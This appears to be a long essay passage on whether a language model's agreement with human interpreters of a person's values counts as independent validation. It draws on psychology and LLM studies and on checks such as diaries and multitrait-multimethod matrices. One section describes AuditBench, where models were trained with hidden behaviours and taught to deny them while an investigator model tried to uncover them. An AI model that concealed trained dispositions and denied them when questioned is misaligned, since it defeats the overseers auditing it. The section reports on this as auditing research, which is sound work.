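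If learning from unverified interpretations made an interpreter's agreement worthless, the doctor's agreement with Ann's sister would be worthless too. He too learned to interpret people largely from other people, who told him why his uncle was sulking and what the villain in a story wanted, and hardly any of them checked whether they were right. But the doctor also has wants of his own to compare with Ann's, and patients who tell him when he has misread them. The argument against the model therefore depends on whether it can get anything comparable from text.

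### Psychology research as a source of assumptions

Armstrong once suggested that text could supply the missing assumptions. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* restates his theorem as the claim that people's preferences and biases together contain more information than their behaviour, so a machine has to get the rest from somewhere else. If the machine already understood human concepts, it might be enough to tell it to "look through this collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true". A commenter observed that Armstrong understands human concepts himself, and asked whether that instruction would lead him to the right assumptions. Armstrong replied that it would not, but that it would get much closer than other approaches do and might be refined.

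Armstrong wants the machine to pick up human assumptions, and psychology research is a sensible place to find them because it records human opinion. The circularity charge is no objection to that use. It does apply when someone uses the same research to check whether the assumptions are true. Anyone can repeat the anchoring experiments and measure the effect again, but that doesn't test the interpretation of the effect as a bias rather than a taste. An instruction to take the research as roughly true covers both the measurement and the interpretation, so it is itself a very large normative assumption.

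### What the text contains

The charge describes training text as a heap of interpretations, but a good deal of it is something else.

| Kind of text | Example | What it could add to shared opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions to others | "She obviously regretted that cake." | Nothing except how people usually interpret such a lunch |
| First-person testimony | "I only said I was dieting to please my sister." | Evidence that only the writer has |
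| Records of acts and outcomes | "She sent the cake back and ordered a salad." | Behaviour that the interpreters did not see |
| Corrections and regrets | "We all thought she wanted to diet, and she didn't." | Cases in which an agreed interpretation failed |
| Any writing, considered as an act | A glowing review of a bakery | Clues to what the writer was trying to do |

First-person testimony is the most obvious exception. Thousands of people may have written about why they announced a diet, drawing on evidence that no observer had. A model trained on their accounts might give more weight than the people at Ann's table do to the possibility that she was humouring her sister.

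Testimony has limits, though. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) measured the values of people and language models with a questionnaire and by the choices they made in a set of scenarios. For both, the values they professed corresponded only weakly to the values their choices expressed. The mismatch doesn't show that the testimony was false. If someone claims to value generosity and then makes the selfish choice, an interpreter still has to decide, as with Ann's lunch, whether she was wrong about herself or failed to live up to what she wanted.

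A model can learn from records of acts and outcomes what people do in situations that Ann's sister has never seen. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that even an interpreter who knew everything Ann would do couldn't tell from that alone what she wants.

Corrections damage the charge most because they contradict its second premise. Somebody accepted an attribution, then learned something and withdrew it. A model trained on enough of these stories could learn which kinds of agreed interpretation tend to fail. Still, a correction is only as good as the reason for preferring the later version. People believe Ann's Tuesday confession because they assume nobody would invent something so awkward. People also write corrections only for mistakes they notice. If everyone misread Ann and she never said so, the text will contain the misreading and no correction.

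### Writing as behaviour

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, starts from the fact that people write for reasons. On his account, a writer has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I to communicate something, and produces a text U. A model sees only the texts, whose probabilities are

p(U) = Σ p(B, D) × p(I | B, D) × p(U | I)

where the sum runs over every combination of beliefs, desires and intentions. Predicting how a text continues is easier for a system that can tell what sort of writer began it. Andreas argues that language models sometimes infer rough, partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions for this reason, and that these representations affect what the models produce next.

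Andreas illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and a third believe everything in both. Each unsigned article lists ten statements its author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. He could then identify a new article's type of author with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through the article. He also describes a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews. The training data did not include the star ratings, but a single unit inside the network predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92 per cent accuracy.

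In both cases the network recovered something about the writers that nobody had labelled for it and that did not depend on other people's opinions of them. So text contains information beyond shared opinion, and models can extract some of it.

But in a second encyclopedia, the authors who believe the first set of statements might write only statements from the second set, and vice versa. Its articles would be indistinguishable from those in the first encyclopedia. A network trained on them would sort the authors just as well, but anyone who took the articles at face value would be wrong about what two thirds of the authors believed. Andreas knew that his authors were sincere because he had invented them. With real reviews, the network can detect that a writer is praising a toaster, but not that he is doing so because he wants the fee.

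The theorem about behaviour therefore applies to text too. In Andreas's formula, p(I | B, D) corresponds to the planner, because it describes how people get from what they want to what they try to say. Different desires, combined with different ways of acting on them, could produce exactly the same library. That library includes testimony, confessions and regrets, so these can change an interpreter's mind about Ann only if the interpreter also assumes something, such as that people usually mean what they write.

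### Predicting people and agreeing with them

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that separate a model's accuracy about people from its agreement with them. The experiments tested five models current in the spring of 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In the first experiment, the models had to predict which of two gambles people would choose. A typical problem might offer $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each of the 9,831 problems. Liu and colleagues compared people's choices and the models' predictions with a simple rule for rational choice, which is to take the gamble with the higher expected value (the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability).

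| | Correlation with the expected-value rule | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | – |
| GPT-4o, answering at once | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step first | 0.94 | 0.61 |

When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, it predicted people's choices somewhat better, but its predictions followed the expected-value rule almost perfectly. People depart from that rule in regular ways. For instance, they tend to avoid risk when they have a good chance of winning and to seek it when they have a small chance of winning a lot.

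Comparing 0.94 with 0.48 is slightly unfair, because the rule gives a single answer to each problem, as did GPT-4o when it reasoned, while the figure for people comes from the percentage who chose each gamble. Percentages will usually match a yes-or-no rule less closely than yes-or-no answers do. But this can't explain much of the gap, because the models' correlations with expected value were only slightly lower when Liu and colleagues asked them to estimate the percentages. They also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, and these predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

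Liu and colleagues suspect that the training text is part of the cause. Writers and editors remove mistakes and bad arguments from articles and books before publication, so the text may make people's thinking look better than it is. If so, a model's training data is a biased sample of human behaviour, and adding more of the same text would not correct the bias.

The second experiment went in the opposite direction, from choices to preferences. It adapted a 2017 study by Jern and colleagues, in which people ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked sweet X. In one choice, somebody takes X and leaves a group containing sweets A and B. In another, somebody takes X when there is nothing else on offer. Liu and colleagues had the models compare the choices two at a time and built a ranking from the results. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with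 the human ranking at 0.97 when the model reasoned first and at 0.65 when it answered at once.

The correlation of 0.97 measures consensus, not how well GPT-4o works out what people want, because the task has no true answer to compare with the ranking. The 47 choices are patterns that cover the main ways such a choice can be structured, and the participants knew nothing about how much the chooser valued any of the sweets. Liu and colleagues could compare GPT-4o only with what other interpreters said and with mathematical models of rational inference.

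The best mathematical models assume noisy rationality and use Bayes' rule to infer values from a choice. The human ranking correlated with these models' rankings at 0.98, but the models' rankings are correct only for a chooser who is noisily rational. Someone on a diet may take one sweet and leave two because she wants fewer sweets, in which case her choice is weak evidence of how much she likes X.

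A second version of the experiment replaced the sweets with electric shocks of different kinds. Taking one sweet when you could have had two others suggests that you like it a great deal, but taking one shock to avoid two others suggests very little, because almost anybody would. The pattern of the choice is the same in both versions, so the conclusions differ only because of an assumption about what people enjoy. In the shock version, GPT-4o's ranking correlated with the human one at 0.87, compared with at most 0.74 for the mathematical models. GPT-4o may have learned ways that people interpret each other that the mathematical models leave out, or it may simply take shortcuts like theirs.

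### The assumption that other people are rational

Jern and colleagues found that people interpret one another as almost perfectly rational. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, in which people expected others to be less affected by risk than they were themselves. The participants correctly predicted the direction in which others would depart from the expected-value rule, but underestimated how far.

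So people and models seem to share an assumption that is false, at least about gambling. The circularity charge is about this situation. If GPT-4o's answer and Ann's sister's judgement both rest on the assumption that people choose what serves them best, both will lean towards the view that Ann ate the cake because she wanted it, and their agreement would not protect against the error.

The results don't quite establish this. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked people to predict the choices in the gambling problems, so nobody knows whether people would have made the same mistakes as GPT-4o or smaller mistakes. Assuming that people choose rationally may also be reasonable for sweets, where there are no probabilities to weigh, even though it fails for gambles. People evidently don't assume that everyone is rational about everything, since they sometimes describe someone as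 a lapsed dieter.

### What later tests found

Newer models have replaced all five that Liu and colleagues tested. In September 2026, *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov) reported tests of 12 later models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In about 140,000 problems, the models chose between a standard and a premium version of a product, such as jam. Some problems presented the purchase as a treat, and others presented it as a chore. People buy the premium version more often when they are treating themselves, and every model also chose it more often when the purchase was presented as a treat. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose it in those problems.

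According to the theory Sun and colleagues used, people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. They checked whether the same was true of the models by slightly varying the prices and descriptions, which they could do for ten of the twelve. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and cue showed both of the changes the theory predicts. In 12 per cent, both changes went the opposite way, and in 62 per cent, one went as predicted and the other didn't. Sun and colleagues conclude that matching people's choices doesn't show that a model arrives at them as people do. They took the human pattern from theory and earlier studies and did not give people the same problems, so part of the difference between models and people could come from the problems.

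If models worked exactly as people do, they would make the same mistakes, and their agreement would be almost worthless. Evidence that they work differently therefore weakens the circularity charge a little, because it is a reason to hope that some of their mistakes are different too, which would make their agreement more informative. It is only a modest reason, because training pushes a model towards human answers, including wrong ones, however the model reaches them.

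Other recent studies suggest that models' own choices have become more rational. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models score higher on rationality when they reason before answering. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) finds that newer models are closer to risk-neutral in realistic stories, and suggests that they have become better at applying the expected-value rule. But Sun and colleagues found no general decline in the influence of context, which remained strong in the most advanced models and sometimes grew when models reasoned.

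None of this settles whether newer models still expect too much rationality from people, because a model can choose one way and predict that others will choose another. *S1CogBench* (2026) reports that a Qwen model earned more than any other open model in a task where players could pay attention to more or less information before deciding. Yet the same model predicted human choices worse than assigning every option the same probability would have.

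How researchers question the model also matters. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) finds that asking a model what proportion of people would give each response, and how much their answers would vary, recovers the range of human responses better than the usual prompts do. But the models were bad at estimating their own errors, so a model's confidence about Ann would be a poor guide to whether it had read her correctly.

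### Reading the values of whole countries

People from one culture can agree about people from another and be wrong, and a model trained mainly on the first culture's writing could repeat the error. Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari (2026), in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, test for this using evidence other than the interpreters' own judgments. They asked several versions of GPT how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire about six moral concerns, including care for others, loyalty and purity. They then compared the estimates with the answers of 90,802 people from those countries, weighted to match each country's mix of ages and sexes (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*).

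The models overestimated how much people in some Western countries, such as the United States and Australia, care about morality overall, and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their estimates were furthest from the survey in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. They also tended to overestimate concern for care and underestimate concern for purity. The language of the questions does not explain the underestimates. When Zewail and colleagues surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages and put the questions to the models in the same languages, the models again underestimated moral concern in non-Western populations.

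The people in the main survey answered online, so they may have been better educated and more cosmopolitan than their neighbours. The GPT versions Dolan names (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) are also old by now. Atari thinks the errors reflect both the training text and the later stage at which developers make a model behave suitably as a chatbot. Human reviewers guide that stage, and Dolan notes that many of them are Western, so a model can also acquire a particular group's opinions from them.

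Atari also says that AI systems can reproduce people's distorted views of other groups. This is plausible, but the comparison Dolan describes is between models and survey answers. To show that the models share a human error, one would also need to ask people in, say, Chicago to estimate how Moroccans would answer.

Judgments of faces provide more direct evidence of a shared error. People readily decide from a photograph that a stranger is trustworthy or competent, although a face gives them no good grounds to do so. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) reports 13 experiments on whether models do the same, and GPT-4o reliably did. It also judged the faces of primates this way, although its training data did not include them, so it was not merely repeating remarks about particular faces. If three people and GPT-4o all judge that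 a man looks dishonest, their agreement is not evidence that he is.

A model can also accurately predict a mistaken belief. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) concerns what people believe about one another's support, and Andre and colleagues' survey showed that people greatly underestimate that support in all 125 countries. Anyone who used a model's accurate predictions of these beliefs to estimate how many people support climate action would therefore underestimate it too.

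### Circular tests and dependent judges

A model's agreement is worthless as evidence if the model would have agreed just as often had the verdict been false. This would happen if Ann's sister had posted an account of the lapse online and the model were repeating her post. Usually the dependence is only partial. Suppose that the verdict of Ann's three interpreters is 80 per cent likely to be right. Suppose also that the model agrees with 95 per cent of such verdicts when they are right and with 90 per cent when they are wrong. If it agrees, the odds that they are right rise by a factor of

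0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06

and the probability goes from 80 to 80.9 per cent. If it disagrees, the odds are multiplied by 0.05 / 0.10, or one half, and the probability falls to 66.7 per cent. With these invented numbers, a model that has learned to sound like people is hardly worth consulting for support, but its disagreement is a good reason to look at Ann's case again. Consulting several models would add little if they learned from similar text, for the same reason that a thousand interpreters with shared errors add little to ten.

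Whether a test is circular depends on what it is meant to show. The correlation of 0.97 in Liu and colleagues' second experiment is good evidence that GPT-4o had learned how people infer preferences, which is what Armstrong would want a machine to learn. But the experiment compares GPT-4o's ranking only with other rankings, so it provides no evidence that people's inferences are correct. This would be true even if GPT-4o had never read anything about human motives.

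Some tests of models are not circular in this way. For *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how people would respond in each condition and compared the predicted effects with the real ones. Many of the studies came out after the text that GPT-4 learned from, so it could not have been repeating their published results. An earlier version with 476 effects, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, at least as good as that of human forecasters. A model that only repeated unverified opinions probably could not do this. But the experiments measured how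 people respond to survey questions, and predicting those responses accurately does not show which of them express what people want.

There is similar evidence about how language models explain individual choices. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) begins with a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Anyone would guess that she cares about small classes and not about alphabetical order, but a standard statistical model of preferences treats every difference between the two universities as an equally plausible reason. Language models, when asked to explain a choice in words, tend to offer the sort of reason a person would.

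To test whether these reasons are useful, Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model list reasons for choosing one option over another, then condensed the lists into ten dimensions. For films, these included emotional depth, humour and suspense. They fitted a preference model to each participant's 20 choices using only these ten dimensions, and tested it on held-back choices. Its accuracy was 8.1 percentage points higher for moral dilemmas, and 6.8 points higher for films, than that of a preference model restricted to ten random dimensions.

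This is an answer to the strongest form of the circularity charge. The reasons came from a model trained on human text, and they helped predict what particular people the model had never encountered would choose next. But they may not be the participants' real reasons. For films, a purely statistical method picked ten dimensions, with no explanation attached, that predicted choices about equally well.

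Participants' approval of the explanations is weaker evidence than it seems. In one version of the film experiment, people could confirm or delete the guesses about their tastes that appeared after each choice. They clearly preferred the summary that used this feedback, although the feedback did not improve the predictions. In *AI and My Values* (2026), people compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which. One came from their own answers to a questionnaire, and the other from a language model that had read their casual conversations with a chatbot. Three quarters thought the questionnaire chart described them better, and a quarter chose the model's.

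The model's reading could also influence the person it described. It gave one man a low score for a value he had never talked about, and its explanation was so fluent that he began to doubt his view of himself. If Ann reads the model's persuasive account of why she lapsed and then agrees with it, her agreement may no longer be independent of the model.

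## What would count as independent validation?

A check on an interpretation is independent to the extent that it could still contradict the interpreters if they shared a bias. Suppose that Ann's sister, her doctor and the stranger all tend to believe anybody who announces a diet. Asking one more person about Ann's lunch is a poor check on their reading if that person has the same tendency.

A tossed coin would contradict them half the time, so the ability to contradict isn't enough. An independent check has to contradict the agreed reading more often when the reading is false than when it is true, even though every interpreter has the bias:

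P(contradicts | reading false, bias shared) > P(contradicts | reading true, bias shared)

The table compares two checks, using invented numbers. The last two columns show how much each result multiplies the odds that Ann lapsed.

| Check | Contradicts a true reading | Contradicts a false reading | Factor if it supports the reading | Factor if it contradicts the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second doctor who heard Ann announce the diet | 3% | 5% | 1.02 | 0.60 |
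| Ann's private diary | 10% | 60% | 2.25 | 0.17 |

The diary contradicts a true reading more often than the second doctor does, but it is still far more useful, because the doctor would nearly always agree whether or not the reading was true.

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Campbell and Fiske also treat independence as a matter of degree. They call agreement between two very similar ways of measuring the same thing reliability, and agreement between two very different ways validity. By that standard, the agreement between Ann's sister and her doctor is closer to reliability, because both heard the announcement.

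### Predicting new behaviour

Ann's next meal can differ from what all her interpreters expect. Suppose a café lets her order lunch at breakfast and doesn't allow changes. Someone who thinks she wants to diet and gives in only when cake is in front of her might put the chance that she orders salad at 70 per cent. Someone who thinks she simply likes cake at lunch might put it at 20 per cent. If she orders salad, the odds shift towards the first interpretation by a factor of 3.5.

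The test works because each interpreter has committed to a restricted model, which specifies both what Ann wants and how she acts on it. A wrong prediction can refute such a model, but testing predictions can't distinguish between models that predict the same behaviour, such as those of the lapsed dieter and her twin with the opposite wants.

An interpreter can also keep a refuted model by adding an assumption to it, such as that Ann ordered salad because her sister was reading over her shoulder. The café should therefore ask interpreters to write down their predictions in advance, along with any circumstances they think would change those predictions.

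### Asking her again

Ann has evidence that nobody else has, so what she says in private could contradict everyone else's interpretation of her values. The studies of Saudi husbands and hospital patients relied on self-reports for this reason. A considered self-report, in which the researcher tells Ann the relevant facts, gives her time and makes sure she has nobody to please, is stronger evidence than a quick answer.

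This check assumes that Ann knows what she wanted and is willing to say so. It fails if she infers what she wanted the same way others do, reasoning that she had announced a diet and so must have slipped. A researcher can reduce this risk by asking for particulars instead of a verdict. Ann is less likely to rely on a theory of dieting if asked whether she had decided on cake before she reached the café than if asked whether she "really" wanted it.

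A slightly different test is to ask Ann which account she endorses after she hears the case for calling the lunch a lapse and the case for calling it a treat. Her answer might only reflect which case was put more fluently, as with the man who began to doubt himself after reading a language model's account of his values. If people tend to endorse whichever case they heard last, their endorsements are mostly a product of the procedure. Even a stable endorsement might reflect what Ann would like to want from now on rather than what she wanted at lunch.

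Regret seems harder to fake. If Ann lapsed, she should be sorry the next morning, and if the cake was a deliberate treat, she should be content. But she might regret it because the cake made her ill or because she saw her sister's reaction. Contentment can mislead too, because people often come to accept what they have done. A researcher could compare dieters whose families found out about the cake with dieters whose families never did. If only the first group is sorry, the regret probably comes from disapproval, so it reflects the family's reading and doesn't test it. If both groups are equally sorry, that explanation seems less likely, although a dieter can feel her family's disapproval even when they aren't there.

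### Changing what a person knows

Sometimes a person's choice looks odd only because she lacks a fact. If researchers supply the fact and her choice changes, they learn something about what she wanted. For example, if Ann's sister sincerely tells her that she doesn't mind whether Ann diets, and Ann then stops, she was probably dieting for her sister. Observers can notice this change without sharing the family's assumptions about dieters.

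The check assumes that the new fact changes Ann's beliefs but not what she wants. It can fail because telling someone a fact is also a social act. Ann may hear "I don't mind" as "I've given up on you", and diet harder.

The result is harder to interpret when a choice doesn't change. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) cites a 1983 study in which researchers told shoppers that branded and unbranded medicines had similar active ingredients. This had no discernible effect on what they chose. The shoppers may have wanted the brand for its own sake, or they may not have believed or taken in what they were told.

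In 2013 an American pharmacy chain charged $6.29 for 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin and $1.99 for its own version, which had the same dose and active ingredient. Someone who buys Bayer may value something about the brand or may wrongly think that its tablets work better, and the purchase alone doesn't show which. Bronnenberg and colleagues avoided this difficulty by looking at people who already knew how the products compare.

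Bronnenberg and colleagues matched shopping records for 2004 to 2011 with a survey that asked shoppers to name the active ingredients of well-known headache remedies. The average shopper got 59 per cent right and pharmacists got 89 per cent. The average shopper chose a national brand for 26 per cent of purchases, and pharmacists for only 9 per cent. Pharmacists differ from other people in income and in where they shop, so the researchers compared shoppers with similar incomes who used the same chain in the same market and quarter. Pharmacists and physicians were still 15 percentage points more likely than other shoppers to buy the store's version. Having a health occupation also made a sizeable difference among people who no longer worked and so would not have been getting free samples.

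Pharmacists' purchases are a good independent check, because a pharmacist buying aspirin for her own headache isn't judging what anyone values. Even if every interpreter believed that people who buy Bayer want Bayer, those purchases could still be evidence against that belief. The inference depends on the large assumption that the brand is worth as much to an informed shopper as to an uninformed one. Bronnenberg and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that it could be false. If believing in Bayer makes it relieve a headache better, an uninformed shopper gets a benefit that a pharmacist doesn't, and informing her could leave her worse off.

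Experts are also informed about only some things. Chefs bought store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda 77 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the average shopper, but knowing about headache remedies did not predict which salt people bought. For most foods and drinks, even experts were willing to pay extra for national brands. Cake seems more like those products than like aspirin. A nutritionist knows what a slice of cake does to the body, but whether she eats it depends on how much she likes cake and cares about her weight, and Ann may differ from her in both.

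### Brains and bodies

A scan or a pulse reading could also conflict with every interpreter's judgment. But using it as evidence requires an assumption about what the signal represents, and "wanting" has turned out to refer to more than one thing.

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish wanting, the pull that a reward or a reminder of it exerts, from liking, the pleasure of getting it. They and their colleagues destroyed most of the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains that drive the animals towards food. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without help. Yet when the experimenters put sugar solution into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as other rats do. They seemed to like the sugar without wanting it. In other experiments, animals have worked harder for sugar without seeming to enjoy it more.

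Ann's brain activity might therefore show strong wanting when she sees the cake but little pleasure when she eats it. Someone who thought she had ordered it for enjoyment would then have to reconsider. But neither the wanting nor the pleasure is the same as what Ann cares about. A dieter may have a powerful craving for cake, and so want it in Berridge and Robinson's sense, but what matters for the machine ordering her meals is that she would rather not give in.

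Researchers also rely on human judgment to decide what a signal means. They took a rat's licking as a sign of pleasure partly because human babies make similar faces when they taste sugar, and people read those faces as pleasure. For human brains, they usually identify a signal by comparing it with what people report or choose. If those reports share a bias, it can affect the meaning researchers assign to the signal, and a scan that agrees with the interpreters would then be less independent than it looks.

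### Agents whose goals somebody knows

All these checks rely on indirect evidence of what a person wants. One could instead use agents whose goals are known because someone assigned them, and score interpreters on how accurately they identify those goals.

In a simple design with people, each diner at a lunch could draw a sealed card with an instruction on it. One diner must eat as little sugar as possible, another must please the person on her left, and a third may order whatever she fancies. Each earns £20 for following her card. Observers watch the meal and write down what each diner was trying to do. If they all believe that anyone who turns down cake is dieting, they will all misread the diner who refused it to please her neighbour, and the error can be found by checking her card.

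The goals printed on the cards can be used to check an observer's attribution only if the diners adopted those goals. Paying diners for results makes that likely, but it also gives them a desire for money. An observer who says "she is doing it for the money" would be right about the diner but marked wrong against the card.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) use known goals to train an interpreter as well as to test one. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes a model of how the agent plans and works backwards from behaviour to reward. They instead train a neural network to predict rewards from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. They treat behaviour as an indication of a goal, whether or not it is an attempt to achieve that goal. A person can show that she wants a cup by pointing at it, for example.

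They tested this on a simulated robot arm, mostly using 1,280 training tasks with 100 examples of behaviour for each. Given examples from a new task, the network inferred a reward function, and a separate program learned to act on it. A score of 1 meant that the program achieved the goal exactly, and 0 meant that it ended no closer than it began. In one experiment, the arm had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the network saw only gestures in which the arm reached towards the goal without picking anything up. The program scored 0.822 when it acted on the inferred rewards and 0.903 when it acted on the true ones. Three methods that try to copy or rationalise the demonstrator's behaviour scored zero or less, because copying a gesture doesn't move the object.

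Another experiment bears directly on perverse Ann. The arm systematically reached for the wrong place, in the extreme case for the mirror image of the goal. Schwarzer and colleagues found that the network still inferred the rewards well as long as different goals produced different behaviour. A network can learn to reverse what it sees if it has enough examples of arms that go left when the goal is on the right. It needed the known rewards to learn this, because behaviour alone could not have shown whether to reverse the arm's movements.

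Known rewards therefore supply what Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be missing, but only for agents who turn goals into behaviour as the training examples did. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best possible inference as the data grow, under some technical conditions, one of which is that the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the old. A network trained on deliberate eaters would classify Ann as a deliberate eater, and the theorem would not guarantee that this was correct. The method replaces an assumption about Ann's planner with the assumption that her planner resembles those in the training set.

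When the examples labelled with rewards missed parts of the environment, the network also sometimes inferred a reward function that a program could exploit by doing something useless. The rewards all came from simulators, so nobody had to find out what a person wanted. Schwarzer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people carried out tasks with known rewards, and researchers used the results to estimate things like a driver's skill or what somebody wrongly believed the controls would do. Scoring ordinary human interpreters on similar tasks would be a natural next step.

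### Looking for a planted trait

Interpretations can also be checked against a known answer in language models, because developers can train a disposition into a model and then ask someone else to find it. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or steering conversations so that the user becomes attached. They also trained the models not to admit to their behaviour when asked. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investigator. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

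The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts through conversation alone. The most helpful tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format. On the hardest group of models, the average across all tools was only 22.2 per cent. The investigator and the targets are all well behind the best current models, so newer investigators may do better, or newer targets may hide more.

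The errors are at least as informative as the success rates. One behaviour was to become drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Some investigators misread this as flattery of the user, even though they had summaries describing it exactly. In another test, Sheshadri and colleagues altered the targets' internal activity to make them more honest. The targets then often admitted to faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. Without a record of what each model had learned, an investigator might have accepted those confessions. A confession from Ann could also be false, so it would not be enough to validate a reading of her values.

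Among some of the models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour through conversation in only 1 of 16 runs. If each run had been a separate interpreter, fifteen of the sixteen would have missed the behaviour, and nothing in their reports would have shown that they had missed it.

The answer key records a trained behaviour, which is not quite the same as a want. "Defers to users even when they are wrong" describes what a model does, and leaves open whether anything in the model aims at it. The benchmark therefore tests whether an interpreter can find a hidden pattern in a model's behaviour, but not whether the interpreter can tell a lapse from a preference.

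### Why success may not carry over to Ann

Planted goals may be unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 specially trained models with that of the originals while both read unrelated text. The differences revealed the subject of the training. One model had learned to love cats after training only on lists of numbers, and the difference in its activity pointed to words such as "cat" and "kitty". An investigator with access to such differences identified the general aim of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models. Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfit to training examples with a single theme, since mixing in ordinary text mostly removed the traces. Ann's wants developed together over decades, and there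 is no copy of her from before she had them to use for a similar comparison.

An assigned goal also tends to be single, explicit and short-lived. A diner with a card knows the goal written on it, and so do the people who mark the observers' answers. Ann, by contrast, may want to lose weight, enjoy lunch and be good company without ever having decided how much each matters.

The greatest difference is that people rarely lapse from an assigned goal over one paid lunch, so the test leaves out lapses, which are the case in dispute. One could make them more common by inviting hungry people, serving excellent cake and paying them only £2 to refuse it. But a diner who ate the cake may have given in to temptation or may have decided that it was worth more than £2, so we could no longer tell from the card what the diner wanted. The card therefore becomes less reliable as an answer key as the test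 becomes more like Ann's lunch.

Failure is therefore more informative than success. If observers all misread people who are pursuing the simple goals on their cards, their agreement about Ann deserves less trust. Success would show only that they can recognise a goal when someone pursues it steadily, and Ann did not pursue one steadily.

### Two wants and three methods

Researchers can still learn something from imperfect checks by combining several. Campbell and Fiske measure at least two attributes, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations. They use more than one method because every score reflects both the attribute and the method. For example, a teacher who likes a pupil may rate him high on everything, so the ratings for intelligence and for voice rise together. With only one method, researchers can't tell whether the two attributes are related or the teacher is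 being generous.

Campbell and Fiske's examples show how strong this effect can be. In a 1937 study of rats, E. E. Anderson measured hunger and thirst with an obstruction box and with an activity wheel. Hunger on the wheel correlated at 0.87 with thirst on the wheel, but at only 0.48 with hunger in the box. The wheel apparently measured, in large part, how much a rat runs. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren's ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Campbell and Fiske call this "almost total invalidity", although the word test was so unreliable that it could hardly have correlated strongly with anything.

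For Ann, the two attributes could be wanting to diet and wanting to please one's family, since interpreters may mistake one for the other. A correlation requires many people, so suppose that 200 people who have announced diets take part, including Ann. The researchers use three methods:

- **Interpreters.** A relative, a doctor and a stranger rate each person on both wants.
- **Diary.** Each person writes privately about her meals, and the researchers score the entries.
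- **Choices.** Each person orders lunches in advance. How often she leaves out cake when nobody will know measures wanting to diet. How much more often she leaves it out when her family will see the order measures wanting to please them.

All the numbers below are invented. Those in brackets are reliabilities, which for the interpreters means how closely one panel's ratings match another's.

| | Interpreters: diet | Interpreters: please | Diary: diet | Diary: please | Choices: diet | Choices: please |
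|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters: diet | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Interpreters: please | 0.30 | (0.85) | | | | |
| Diary: diet | **0.55** | 0.15 | (0.80) | | | |
| Diary: please | 0.15 | **0.50** | 0.25 | (0.80) | | |
| Choices: diet | **0.50** | 0.10 | **0.55** | 0.15 | (0.75) | |
| Choices: please | 0.10 | **0.45** | 0.15 | **0.50** | 0.20 | (0.75) |

The bold numbers are correlations between different methods of measuring the same want. Campbell and Fiske require them to be clearly above zero, and they range from 0.45 to 0.55. They should also exceed the correlations between different wants measured by different methods, which are at most 0.15, and preferably those between different wants measured by the same method, which are at most 0.30. The last requirement, that the attributes be related in the same way whatever the method, can barely be tested with only two attributes. This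 pattern supports the interpreters. When they say that somebody wants to diet, her diary and her unobserved choices tend to show it too.

Now suppose that the interpreters believe whoever announces a diet most loudly, and that the loudest are the people most anxious to please. The correlations between diary and choices stay as they were, but the interpreters' columns change:

| | Interpreters: diet | Interpreters: please |
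|---|---|---|
| Interpreters: diet | (0.90) | |
| Interpreters: please | 0.60 | (0.85) |
| Diary: diet | **0.10** | 0.15 |
| Diary: please | 0.50 | **0.40** |
| Choices: diet | **0.05** | 0.10 |
| Choices: please | 0.45 | **0.35** |

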